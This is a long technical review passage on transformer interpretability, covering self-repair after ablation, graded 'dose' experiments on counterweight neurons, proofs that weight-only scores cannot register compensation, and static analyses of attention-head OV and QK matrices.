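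Real components needn't match either extreme, and an ordinary ablation takes only two measurements, one before and one after, which can't show how a component responds in between. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the upstream signal gradually. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge factual statements, such as ones about a landmark's location, as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact.

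In each model, one or two neurons turned out to carry much of the verdict. Giving these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the model's total margin between the right and wrong verdicts. To apply part of this change, Ahmad and colleagues define a dose. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, a dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

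$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which is the same for both statements and so carries no information about which is true. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Standard ablations also set a neuron to some value, so each one amounts to a dose, though not one the experimenter chose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2. This replaces the signal for "true" with a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces, rather than just deleting it. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2 and strengthens the existing signal for "false".

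Mean ablation does better on average. If the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, the mean lies near the typical midpoint. But when a pair's two activations are close together, even a small gap between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose. For example, if the neuron's activations on a pair are 2.1 and 1.9, and the mean is 1.5, the dose on the statement with 2.1 is −5. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text is randomly drawn.

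Resample ablation does not control the size of the change it makes, which could explain some of the variation from token to token that Rushing and Nanda found with it. If a later component responds to the size of the change, then different replacement texts will produce different amounts of repair. It is unclear how much of the variation this explains, because the scale for measuring the change is defined only relative to a paired text. Most ordinary text has no natural counterpart, unlike a true statement or a sentence with two names that can be swapped.

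### A response in proportion to the dose

To see how later parts respond, Ahmad and colleagues measured one downstream direction at a time. A direction here is a single neuron, one output channel of a head, or a singular direction of a head or MLP layer. They held the core at a chosen dose and replaced the downstream direction's activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the core is at the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution $E$, which is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

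If a direction switches on only when the core's signal fails, $E$ should stay flat as the dose falls and rise after some threshold. If the direction responds in proportion, $E$ should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, $\text{own}$, is the direction's contribution when the core gives no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal, and a direction with a positive slope a relay.

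The researchers used the weights to choose candidates before any dosing, keeping directions that strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had slopes reliably different from zero. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the candidates were chosen. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

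Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but the 68 only had to show a nonzero slope, which a curved response can also have. They tested for straightness separately, by fitting each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements, and comparing its predictions with the responses measured at +½ and −½. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each direction's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. With one intercept for both kinds of statement, a few of the 68 lines fitted poorly, explaining only about a tenth of the variance.

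For example, the output of one neuron in Qwen's layer 27 lowers the word "false", and its fitted line has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The line puts the neuron's contribution at −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core at its midpoint and −0.63 with the core fully swapped. The measured values at the two ends were about −2.9 and −0.5. At stronger doses the contribution turned positive. The neuron need not have changed function, because a neuron that opposes whatever the core signals will favour the right answer once the core signals the wrong one.

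At the intercept, where the core is neutral, this neuron still opposed the right verdict by 1.79, so most of its opposition came from somewhere other than the core. Across the directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could estimate the core's share of the contribution, the median share was 39% in the intact model.

The response did not depend on instruction tuning, since the same directions also responded in the base models. It also did not depend entirely on swapping activations. Of 31 directions compared, 15 came to support the right verdict on both true and false statements whether the intervention was the swap, a learned disturbance spread across every layer, or both together. In GPT-2 small's two-name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach had reliable slopes, and all seven slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the supposed backup is the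 release of a coupling that was active before the ablation.

### Recruited or standing

The graded response in the two-name task favours that conclusion over an abrupt switch. As Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers in steps of one quarter, the size of the backups' output relative to the intact model rose from 1 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. The extra damage from ablating a backup also grew evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104. Under the toy model's rule, any departure from the normal value triggers the whole response, so the first step would have produced the full increase.

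But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts. The average could rise smoothly even if each head switched on abruptly, because the switching level could vary between heads or between prompts. The dose experiments follow one direction at a time, which rules out variation between heads, but their points are also averages over hundreds of statement pairs. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their half-dose test shows a smooth response but does not exclude other smooth curves. A gate that opens gradually would be hard to distinguish from a line over so short a range.

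Even a perfectly straight line would not show whether a head had been dormant. In a construction that Gong and colleagues use for a proof, a backup contributes $(1-q)\,b$, where $b$ is its activation and $q$ is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 without them. The backup contributes exactly zero in the intact model, but its contribution rises in a straight line as $q$ falls gradually from 1 to 0. The dispute is therefore partly over words, because this head is recruited in that it starts to contribute and standing in that the rule governing its response never changes. A constant slope shows that the ablation did not create the response, but not whether anyone could have noticed the head by its contribution beforehand.

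The backup name movers seem to fall between the extremes. In the intact model, they together give the right name modest support. This is compatible with a negative slope, because a counterweight in this sense opposes the core's signal and need not oppose the answer. For example, one singular direction of a head in Mistral has an intercept of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It supports the right verdict in the intact model and supports it more as the core weakens. Ahmad and colleagues describe every such case as the release of opposition, which fits the Qwen neuron well but fits the Mistral direction rather badly.

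Ahmad and colleagues vouch for the straight-line fit only at doses between +1 and −1, the range between a statement's natural activation and its partner's. On true statements, a neuron in Mistral's last layer that lowers the word "true" barely moved within that range, going from −1.93 to −1.47, but at a dose of −3 it was at +0.23. The fitted line predicts a change of sign at a dose of about −8.9, but the measured change came near −2.8. This neuron is mostly standing opposition inside the natural range, but its response outside that range looks more like a switch. Zero and mean ablation can easily deliver doses of that size, so the line may not hold in the ablation experiments it is meant to explain.

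The counterweights also do not account for a large amount of repair. The main ones that Ahmad and colleagues tracked restored 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention erased in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the base versions. Llama's counterweights were much weaker, with a steepest slope of −0.03. McGrath and colleagues found repair of about 70% at the middle layers of their model, but they removed whole layers and used a different task. The candidate counterweights were only directions with recognisable words at their output, and other components may well do more. The experiments so far make a good case that standing opposition exists and explains some apparent repair, but they do not show that it explains nearly all of it.

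Ahmad and colleagues also leave open whether a counterweight contributes differently because its own activation changes or because later components use its output differently. A proportional response is easier to find by searching the weights, because the connections behind it are already in place and the ratio of the response to the drop in signal is constant. If the response has a threshold, the weights help determine where it lies, but the activations are needed to tell whether a particular ablation crosses it.

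## The formal argument: why a weight-only score cannot register compensation

An ablation changes a model's activations but not its weights, so a score computed from the weights alone cannot register how later layers respond. To put this exactly, let $\theta$ be the trained parameters and $x$ an input. Each activation $h_i(x, \theta)$ depends on both, and an ablation sets one activation to a chosen value $h'$. A weight-only score is a function $S(\theta)$, with neither $x$ nor any activation among its arguments, so

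$$S(\theta \mid \text{set } h_i = h') = S(\theta)$$

for every component, every replacement value and every response by the later layers. In the causal terms of McGrath and colleagues, an ablation replaces the rule that sets one variable with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. A backup head that starts to contribute still follows its old rule, but its input has changed.

This argument uses no facts about transformers, so it can't establish much on its own. The number of parameters in a head is also a function of $\theta$, and no ablation can change it, but nobody would use it to measure importance. $S(\theta)$ avoids compensation because it depends only on the weights, but for the same reason it ignores usage, since without $x$ the score is the same for every text and every input distribution.

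### A toy model with three heads

Suppose the residual stream carries two input signals, $u$ and $v$, and three heads add to the answer's logit. Head A copies $u$, so it writes $a = u$. Head B comes later, reads both $u$ and A's output, and writes $0.8(u - a)$. Head C writes $2v$, but $v$ is 0 on every input the model ever meets. The logit is

$$y = a + 0.8(u - a) + 2v$$

On an input with $u = 1$, the intact model's A writes 1, B and C write 0, and the logit is 1. Zero-ablating A removes its contribution of 1, but B now writes 0.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8.

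| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in the intact model | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating the head alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating the head together with A | – | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Gain in the head's own weights | 1 | 1.13 | 2 |
| Gain on A's output | – | −0.8 | 0 |

B's gain is 1.13 rather than 0.8 because B reads two signals, $u$ and A's output. If these lie along perpendicular directions in the stream, B has a single channel with a gain of $0.8 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$.

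Ranking the heads by gain puts C first and A last, although A writes the whole answer and C never writes anything. The ranking is therefore a bad guide to what the heads do, even though no ablation can change it.

The weights do, however, reveal how B responds to A. B has a gain of −0.8 on A's output, so it must write more whenever A writes less. Ablating the heads one at a time does not show this, and makes B look as inactive as C. Ahmad and colleagues would call B a counterweight to A.

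Multiplying through the weights gives the effect of ablating A. A's output reaches the logit directly with a gain of 1 and through B with a gain of −0.8, for a total of 0.2, which exactly matches the drop in the logit when A is ablated. This total comes from the weights alone and no ablation changes it, yet it already includes B's response. A weight-only score can therefore register compensation if it follows A's output through the later heads, but not if it is based only on A's own matrix.

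The calculation is easy because the toy model is linear and its attention is fixed. In a real transformer, the gain from one head to another also depends on attention weights, MLP activations and normalisation, which change with the text.

### Direct effects from an intact run

A researcher can avoid compensation and still run the model on inputs. McGrath and colleagues read direct effects from an ordinary run, where nothing compensates because nothing has been removed. The result matches the formal direct effect of a zero ablation. Under resample ablation, the two differ by whatever the replacement output directly adds to the answer's logit, which is usually negligible.

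In the toy model, the direct effect in an intact run is 1 for A and 0 for C, which correctly describes both heads' contributions. Immunity to self-repair is therefore no reason to prefer weight-only analysis to measuring an intact run. The better reason is that the weights show what B would do without A, even though B's direct effect is 0.

Some measures taken from an intact run include compensation. The gradient of the logit with respect to $a$ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because it includes the downstream response to a small change in $a$. Gradient-based attribution would therefore give A a score of 0.2, just as ablation does. To exclude compensation, a measure must hold the other components fixed.

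### Editing the weights and rerunning the model

Researchers can also edit the weights, for example by deleting the weaker singular directions of an OV matrix, and then measure how much worse the model performs. This measurement is an ablation, although it may look like weight analysis.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the equivalence for any single component. Let the component write $Wc(x)$, where $c(x)$ is its internal activation and $W$ its output matrix, and let $\Pi$ be a projection that keeps some directions and deletes the rest. One can replace $W$ with $\Pi W$ and run the edited model. Alternatively, one can leave the weights alone, project the component's output during the run, and recompute everything after it. The model computes $c(x)$ before it applies $W$, so the edit doesn't affect $c(x)$, and

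$$(\Pi W)\,c(x) = \Pi\,\big(W c(x)\big)$$

Both methods add the same vector to the residual stream, so every later component receives the same input and responds the same way. Truncating an OV matrix to its strongest singular directions is a projection of this kind.

Khemais checked this on five small transformers with 400 inputs each. The two methods differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error, while the typical margin between the candidate answers was 3.9 to 8.5 logits. When Khemais estimated the deleted directions from different data for each method, the gap rose to as much as 6.6 logits, so the test could have detected a real discrepancy.

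The same thing happens in the toy model if we halve A's gain. A then writes 0.5, B writes 0.4, and the logit falls by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Compensation can therefore affect the test of a weight-only score even though it cannot affect the score. If a researcher prunes the directions that a score ranks low and the model still performs well, those directions may have been unimportant, or later layers may have compensated for their removal.

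### Opposition and redundancy in the trained weights

The invariance argument covers only changes that an intervention causes. Training may already have produced components that oppose or duplicate one another, and the weights contain all of them.

When a later component opposes an earlier one, a weight-only score overstates the earlier one's importance. Suppose head B erases part of A's output by writing $-0.8a$ instead of $0.8(u - a)$. With $u = 1$, the intact logit is 0.2, but A's gain is still 1, five times its net contribution. McGrath and colleagues likewise warn that a layer's direct effect is not enough to interpret its output if a later MLP layer partly undoes what the first layer writes.

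An analyst also cannot tell the two versions of B apart by studying A alone. In both, A has a gain of 1, a direct effect of 1 and an ablation cost of 0.2, but B is an idle backup in the original version and cancels most of A's output in the new one. The versions differ in B's weight on $u$, so the analyst has to read B's weights as well. This may be harder in real models. Ahmad and colleagues could use the alignment between weights to predict which couplings would be stronger, but not whether a coupling would support or oppose the signal.

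Redundancy causes a different kind of overcounting. In the original toy model, A and B have gains of 1 and 0.8 on $u$, which add up to 1.8, but the intact model produces a logit of only 1 when $u = 1$. The sum is too high because an inventory of weights counts every copy of a function in full, whether or not the copies are ever active at the same time.

Gong and colleagues had a similar problem when they assembled their second reference set, five dormant heads identified without ablation. Attention patterns and OV matrices picked out a family of name-copying heads that included both active and dormant ones. To separate them, Gong and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the answer in an intact run, which requires activations as well as weights. The three largest contributors were the three known name movers, and three of the five dormant heads were on Wang and colleagues'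 original list of backups.

### Distinguishing a backup from an irrelevant head

In the intact toy model, B and C look the same on the usual measurements. Both write 0, and ablating either one changes nothing. Their derivatives are also equal, since adding a small amount to either output would raise the logit by that amount. But once A is ablated, B supplies most of the answer and C still does nothing.

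Gong and colleagues define an intact-state score as one that depends on only three quantities for a unit in the undamaged model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. They prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same values for all three. Any intact-state score must then be equal for the two units, although only the backup matters after the primary components are removed.

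The proof constructs a model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant unit $n$, whose activations $a_b$ and $a_n$ are both 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

Here $w$ is the contribution the model needs, $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else, and $q$ is, as before, 1 with the primary components present and 0 without them. With $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup has no effect and the derivative with respect to it is zero. The same is true of $n$, because it does not appear in the formula. With $q = 0$, the backup supplies all of $w$.

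This result does not apply to weights because they are not among the three facts. The formula contains $a_b$ but not $a_n$, and in a real network the weights determine the formula. Someone who reads the weights can therefore see a difference that no intact-state score can detect. In the toy model, the difference is that B reads A's output and C does not.

The proposition doesn't show that weight analysis will find backups in practice. A ranking by gain would still choose C over B, and in a large network the relevant connection may pass through many components. The proposition also doesn't rule out every method that uses an intact model. A score that compares the activity of two heads uses facts about more than one unit, which is why Gong and colleagues could rank the backups well by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers.

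Weight-only scores have a matching limitation. If the toy model keeps the same weights but receives some inputs on which $v = 1$, C adds 2 to the logit on those inputs, more than A and B together could supply when $u = 1$. $S(\theta)$ is the same as it was when $v$ was always 0, so no function of the weights alone can determine whether C is useless or the most important head in the model.

### When patching and ablation disagree without repair

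Ablation can make a component look less important than activation patching does, even when no component compensates for another. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on a second, carefully chosen input. If the model's answer changes to match the second input, the component seems to carry the relevant information.

Khemais compares patching with ablation in an idealised model. A set of carriers, which can be heads or MLP layers, write along fixed directions, and carrier $i$ writes an amount $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends only on the input. A linear readout turns the sum into a score $s(x)$, whose sign decides between two answers. Let $\beta_i$ be the effect on the score of one unit written by carrier $i$. The theory considers a matched pair of inputs, $x_A$ with a positive score and $x_B$ with a negative one. On $x_B$, the two interventions change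 the score by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big) \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching measures how much the carrier's output differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how large that output is on one of them. Either can be large while the other is small.

Suppose two carriers have $\beta_i = 1$ and nothing else contributes to the score. Each writes 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either carrier from $x_A$ into $x_B$ gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either carrier on $x_B$ gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Each carrier therefore seems sufficient to decide the answer, but neither seems necessary. This involves no self-repair, because the carriers don't respond to each other.

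Khemais presents this as the pattern of the self-repair experiments without any repair mechanism. It does account for the disagreement between patching and ablation, but not for the hydra effect. In the idealised model, ablating a carrier changes the score by exactly as much as it changes that carrier's direct effect, so self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it is always zero. McGrath and colleagues found a gap between these two changes and also observed later layers changing their output, and redundancy among independent carriers cannot produce either result.

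The weights determine the directions and therefore $\beta_i$, which appears in both expressions, but not the amounts $\alpha_i(x_A)$ and $\alpha_i(x_B)$. A weight-only score could correctly identify a carrier that can move the answer, but it couldn't predict the result of either intervention on a particular pair.

### Conditional collapse and its limits

The theory gets its name from what can happen when one ablates a whole set of carriers. If the scores on a matched pair are 3 and −1, and the ablated carriers had contributed +2 and −2, both scores become 1. The model then gives the first answer to both inputs, which is correct for one input and predictably wrong for the other. Khemais proves that the two scores meet at their original average exactly when the removed contributions cancel across the pair and the ablated set accounts for the entire difference between the scores.

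To test this, Khemais trained small transformers to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker indicated whether the key was given directly or in coded form. In one network, ablating a single attention head made the model decode keys that weren't coded, on 93% of the relevant inputs. Ablating the same head and the MLP layer that follows it instead made the model treat coded keys as uncoded, on 97.7% of inputs. If both ablations had met the two conditions, they would have produced the same error. In the second case, the removed contributions were far from cancelling.

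Exact equalities never hold in a trained network, so Khemais also derived a version of the theory with tolerances. Its conditions held in only 10% of the cases tested, although both inputs ended up with the predicted answer in 44.5%. The theory is therefore better at explaining what a collapse is than at predicting when one will occur.

On another network trained for this task, patching the first MLP layer's output changed the answer 85% of the time, but the model still answered 57% of the affected inputs correctly after the weights feeding that output were ablated. This gap is consistent with the difference between the two interventions. Later layers in this network could also have responded to the ablation, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

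In the idealised model, ablating one carrier leaves the others unchanged. Self-repair violates this assumption. Khemais works out the resulting error for a head and the MLP layer in the same block. The MLP reads the stream after the head has written to it, so removing the head changes the MLP's output. If the head wrote only a small amount, the change is roughly proportional to that amount. Across 39 combinations of ablated components in five networks, the idealised model predicted the edited network's answers less well as this kind of interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed on the full set.

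The weights can help bound how large such a response could be. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) uses the weights and the size of the residual stream to bound how sharply the MLP's response can depart from proportionality. The bound held in every test, but it was 650 to 2,400 times the largest value found by sampling, so it is much too loose to predict how much compensation will occur.

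The companion paper also tests the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, with five versions of the two-name task. For each version, Khemais searched for up to six heads and MLP layers that carried the difference between two prompts. On a scale where 1 means that patching fully restored the answer, the effects of patching and ablation differed by 0.224 to 0.852. Ablation removed most of the difference between the prompts in four versions, but left 76% of it in the fifth. The theory doesn't predict how large the gap between patching and ablation should be, and the later layers could also respond in this test, so some of the gap may be self-repair.

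## Readings from the weights alone

A weight-only score is useful only if it describes something the head does. Most static methods work with the OV and QK matrices, and several have identified heads that behaved as predicted when researchers ran the model. These methods can also mislead, often because very different sets of weights can make a head behave in exactly the same way.

### Different weights, same head

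Doubling every value weight of a head and halving every output weight leaves the head's output unchanged, but doubles any score based on the size of its value weights. Such rescaling also changes the gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling the query and key weights against each other makes their gradients scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model computes the same thing.

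The same freedom exists for any invertible matrix, as long as the output weights undo its effect on the value weights. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this and concludes that the head's output determines only the product of the value and output weights, the OV matrix. Rotary position encoding doesn't restrict this freedom, because it acts on queries and keys. The singular values of $W_O$ alone therefore mean very little, because a suitable choice of matrix could make all 64 equal without changing the model's output.

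Working with the products removes most of the ambiguity, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the QK and OV matrices as the canonical description of a head. But the paper notes that one head is equivalent to two heads with the same QK matrix whose OV matrices are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ times the original. A head-by-head inventory would list two weak heads in one model and a single strong head in the other, although both models give identical outputs.

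Normalisation can also make raw weights badly misleading. Before a layer in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues explain that every step except the division is fixed, so an analyst can multiply it into the neighbouring weights, or "fold it in". If the learned gain is 5 for one entry and 0.1 for another, the head is fifty times more sensitive to the first, relative to the second, than it appears from the raw weights. The division can't be folded in because it depends on the text. It rescales all of a head's channels equally at any one position, so channels within a head can still be compared, but paths through different layers are hard to compare.

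McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, folded the gains into a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and inferred what its heads do from the norms of their QK and OV matrices. The model reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. One head in the first layer has a QK norm of 0.37 and an OV norm of 30.16. The small QK norm makes its attention scores nearly equal everywhere, so the head averages over the sequence, and the large OV norm means it writes the result strongly, as a bracket counter should. Another head, with a QK norm of 4.64 and an OV norm of 6.53, attends selectively and matches brackets of the same kind. Of the model's eight heads, the counter caused the greatest loss when ablated. Ablation and the weight analysis agree here, though a two-layer network gives later components little room to compensate.

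### Copying heads

To see what an OV matrix does to actual words, Elhage and colleagues multiplied it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other:

$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

Each column of $M$ lists how much every token's logit rises or falls if the head attends fully to that column's token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries. If the head copies, attending to a token should mostly raise that token's own logit.

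The copying score summarises this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a mixture of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that the tokens in the mixture raise their own logits as a group, and a negative one means that they lower them. The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and −1, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A random matrix scores near zero, since it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Computing the score takes little compute because the nonzero eigenvalues of a product don't change when its factors swap places, so a 64-by-64 matrix is enough.

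In a one-layer model without MLP layers, 10 of the 12 heads turned out to be copying heads, which agreed with direct inspection of the weights. But Elhage and colleagues call positive eigenvalues strong evidence, not proof. A small example shows why. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, so it gets the highest possible copying score, yet its second token lowers its own logit by 1. The matrix copies on average but not for every token.

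Elhage and colleagues suspect, partly because of large negative eigenvalues, that some heads clear information from the residual stream. This matters for self-repair because such erasure would be visible in the weights before any ablation. They also warn that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair. The weights would correctly show the first head as irrelevant to the pair, but that irrelevance would result from how training divided the work.

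### Looking up other operations

Copying is only one operation that $M$ can reveal. Elhelo and Geva built a method called MAPS that searches the same matrix for any relation between single tokens, such as a country and its capital. For a relation $R$ with a list of example pairs $D_R$, the score is the share of pairs for which the target is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when it reads the source:

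$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\big|\{(s,t) \in D_R : t \text{ is in the top } k \text{ for } s\}\big|}{|D_R|}$$

For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%, a cut-off that Elhelo and Geva chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. For example, if a head puts the right capital in the top ten for 20 of 100 countries, it scores 20% and passes. The method also detects suppression, by looking for the targets among the tokens that a head pushes down most.

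They applied this to 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B, and checked it in two ways. First, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. For Llama-3.1 8B, the weight-based scores correlated with the observed ones at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when the head could attend only to that word. With normal attention, the correlation often stayed as high, but for mapping a word to its last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some heads evidently do something else when they can attend to other words in the text.

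The second check was an ablation. Elhelo and Geva zeroed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and compared the damage with that from zeroing equally many random heads. For Pythia-12B, the accuracies on four of the relations were:

| Relation | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
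| Object to broader class | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Copying in general | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

For every relation reported for this model, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, while removing random heads lowered it by at most 13%. Removing the selected heads also lowered performance on unrelated control tasks by up to a third, so some of these heads contribute to other tasks too. In the Llama-3.1 models, the drops in accuracy were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than the drops from removing random heads and the drops on control tasks.

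Self-repair could in principle distort this check, but the design probably limits the effect. Elhelo and Geva removed heads in groups of up to 150 in most models. A backup head that performs the same operation through a similar OV matrix should also have a high score, so the experiment would remove it too. The result therefore validates the group but doesn't show which of its heads the model was relying on.

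MAPS recovered all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Together with similar heads for capitals, it also identified 25 heads that earlier work on this model had not reported. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may serve related tasks. They could equally be backups, or heads that rarely receive a name to copy, and nothing in $M$ distinguishes these possibilities.

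The method is limited by what $M$ can represent. It ignores the QK matrix and the bias terms, and it can express only operations on single tokens, not idioms or positions. It also assumes that a head's input resembles a token embedding, which is exactly true only at the start of the network. This may be why most of the heads that MAPS can classify are in the middle and upper layers. When Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the strongest token mappings of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, it described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in those layers but only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. In a human check, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

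### Singular directions as lists of words

The singular value decomposition separates the OV matrix into channels that an analyst can inspect one by one. Unlike looking up relations, it does not require a list of relations. Each channel's directions have the same dimension as the residual stream, so multiplying one by the unembedding gives every token a score. The top tokens often share a theme. In GPT-2 medium, for example, one late head has separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The direction with the largest singular value is often the least informative, because its top tokens are mostly very common words.

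Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used this reading, which they credit to Millidge and Black, to study heads that help a model state a known fact when the prompt contains a false one. They also recount that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had found heads that influence the choice between the two on questions about capital cities, but that these heads did not generalise well to other subjects. The top tokens of the heads' singular directions were mostly geographical, which explained why.

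A list of words shows a head's topic but not necessarily what the head does with it. Campregher and colleagues concluded from interventions that the heads favouring facts do so by suppressing copying in general, so they also suppress a true statement when the prompt contains one. The words on one side of a channel cannot show this suppression, because flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves the matrix unchanged. Only the two directions together show whether the head promotes or suppresses what it reads.

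According to the *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* documentation for TransformerLens, a widely used tool, numerical instability also makes the results of decomposing weights differ between devices, and the library's default settings don't reproduce the original findings. The settings presumably matter because the library folds normalisation into the weights and recentres them before the decomposition.

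It is also not obvious that training should align a meaningful feature with a singular direction. A head could store three related features at oblique angles, and the decomposition would still return perpendicular directions, each a blend of the three. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* tested the alignment in a model whose features the researchers could observe directly, and found it to be robust. The paper also derives a range of conditions under which to expect it. Alignment is harder to recognise in a real language model, where nobody has the true features to compare with.

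### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its gain over its channels. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If $n$ channels have equal gains and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly $n$. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the entropy is 1.75 ln 2 ≈ 1.21. The effective rank is then about 3.4, which is less than 4 because the four channels have unequal gains.

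Many weak channels can together give a head a high effective rank, even when one channel is much stronger than the rest. A head with one gain of 10 and 63 gains of 0.1 has an effective rank of about 9.7, although its strongest channel is a hundred times stronger than any other. Under some definitions, which use squared singular values, the same head has an effective rank of about 1.1, so published values are comparable only if they use the same definition.

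Effective rank also ignores overall scale, so multiplying a head's OV matrix by a thousand leaves its effective rank unchanged. It is therefore best treated as a measure of breadth. A high value means that the head could move many different kinds of information with similar strength, but that strength may be small. A head that does a single essential job may have an effective rank close to 1.

### Which heads can talk to which

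Self-repair happens between components, so scores for pairs of heads are more relevant to it than scores for single heads. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues measures how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes. With $W_{OV}$ as the earlier head's OV matrix and $W'$ as a matrix of the later head, it is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W' W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

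where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $W'$ is the later head's OV matrix, the score concerns what that head moves. The QK matrix or its transpose gives the effect on its keys or queries, and so on where it attends.

Elhage and colleagues used this to explain induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The only strong connection ran from a previous-token head in the first layer to the keys of several heads in the second. This connection lets a second-layer head attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one and copy the tokens at those positions. As the theory requires, the matrices for matching and for copying both had mostly positive eigenvalues.

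They later found a bug in the code used to make their diagram of the connections, in a shortcut for multiplying low-rank matrices. The corrected diagram kept the main link but showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even an analysis that uses no data can therefore contain calculation errors.

The composition score weights each shared direction by its gain. Suppose an earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, with gains of 10 and 1, and a later head reads two directions with a gain of 1 each. The heads share only one direction. The score is 0.70 if the earlier head's gain on that direction is 10, and 0.07 if it is 1.

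Yamagiwa and colleagues regard this weighting as a fault, because a few dominant directions can hide the rest of the overlap. They also found that the score changes substantially when one preprocesses the weights, for instance by folding in normalisation. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the space that the earlier head can write to with the space that the later head can read from. If $U$ and $U'$ hold perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two spaces,

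$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

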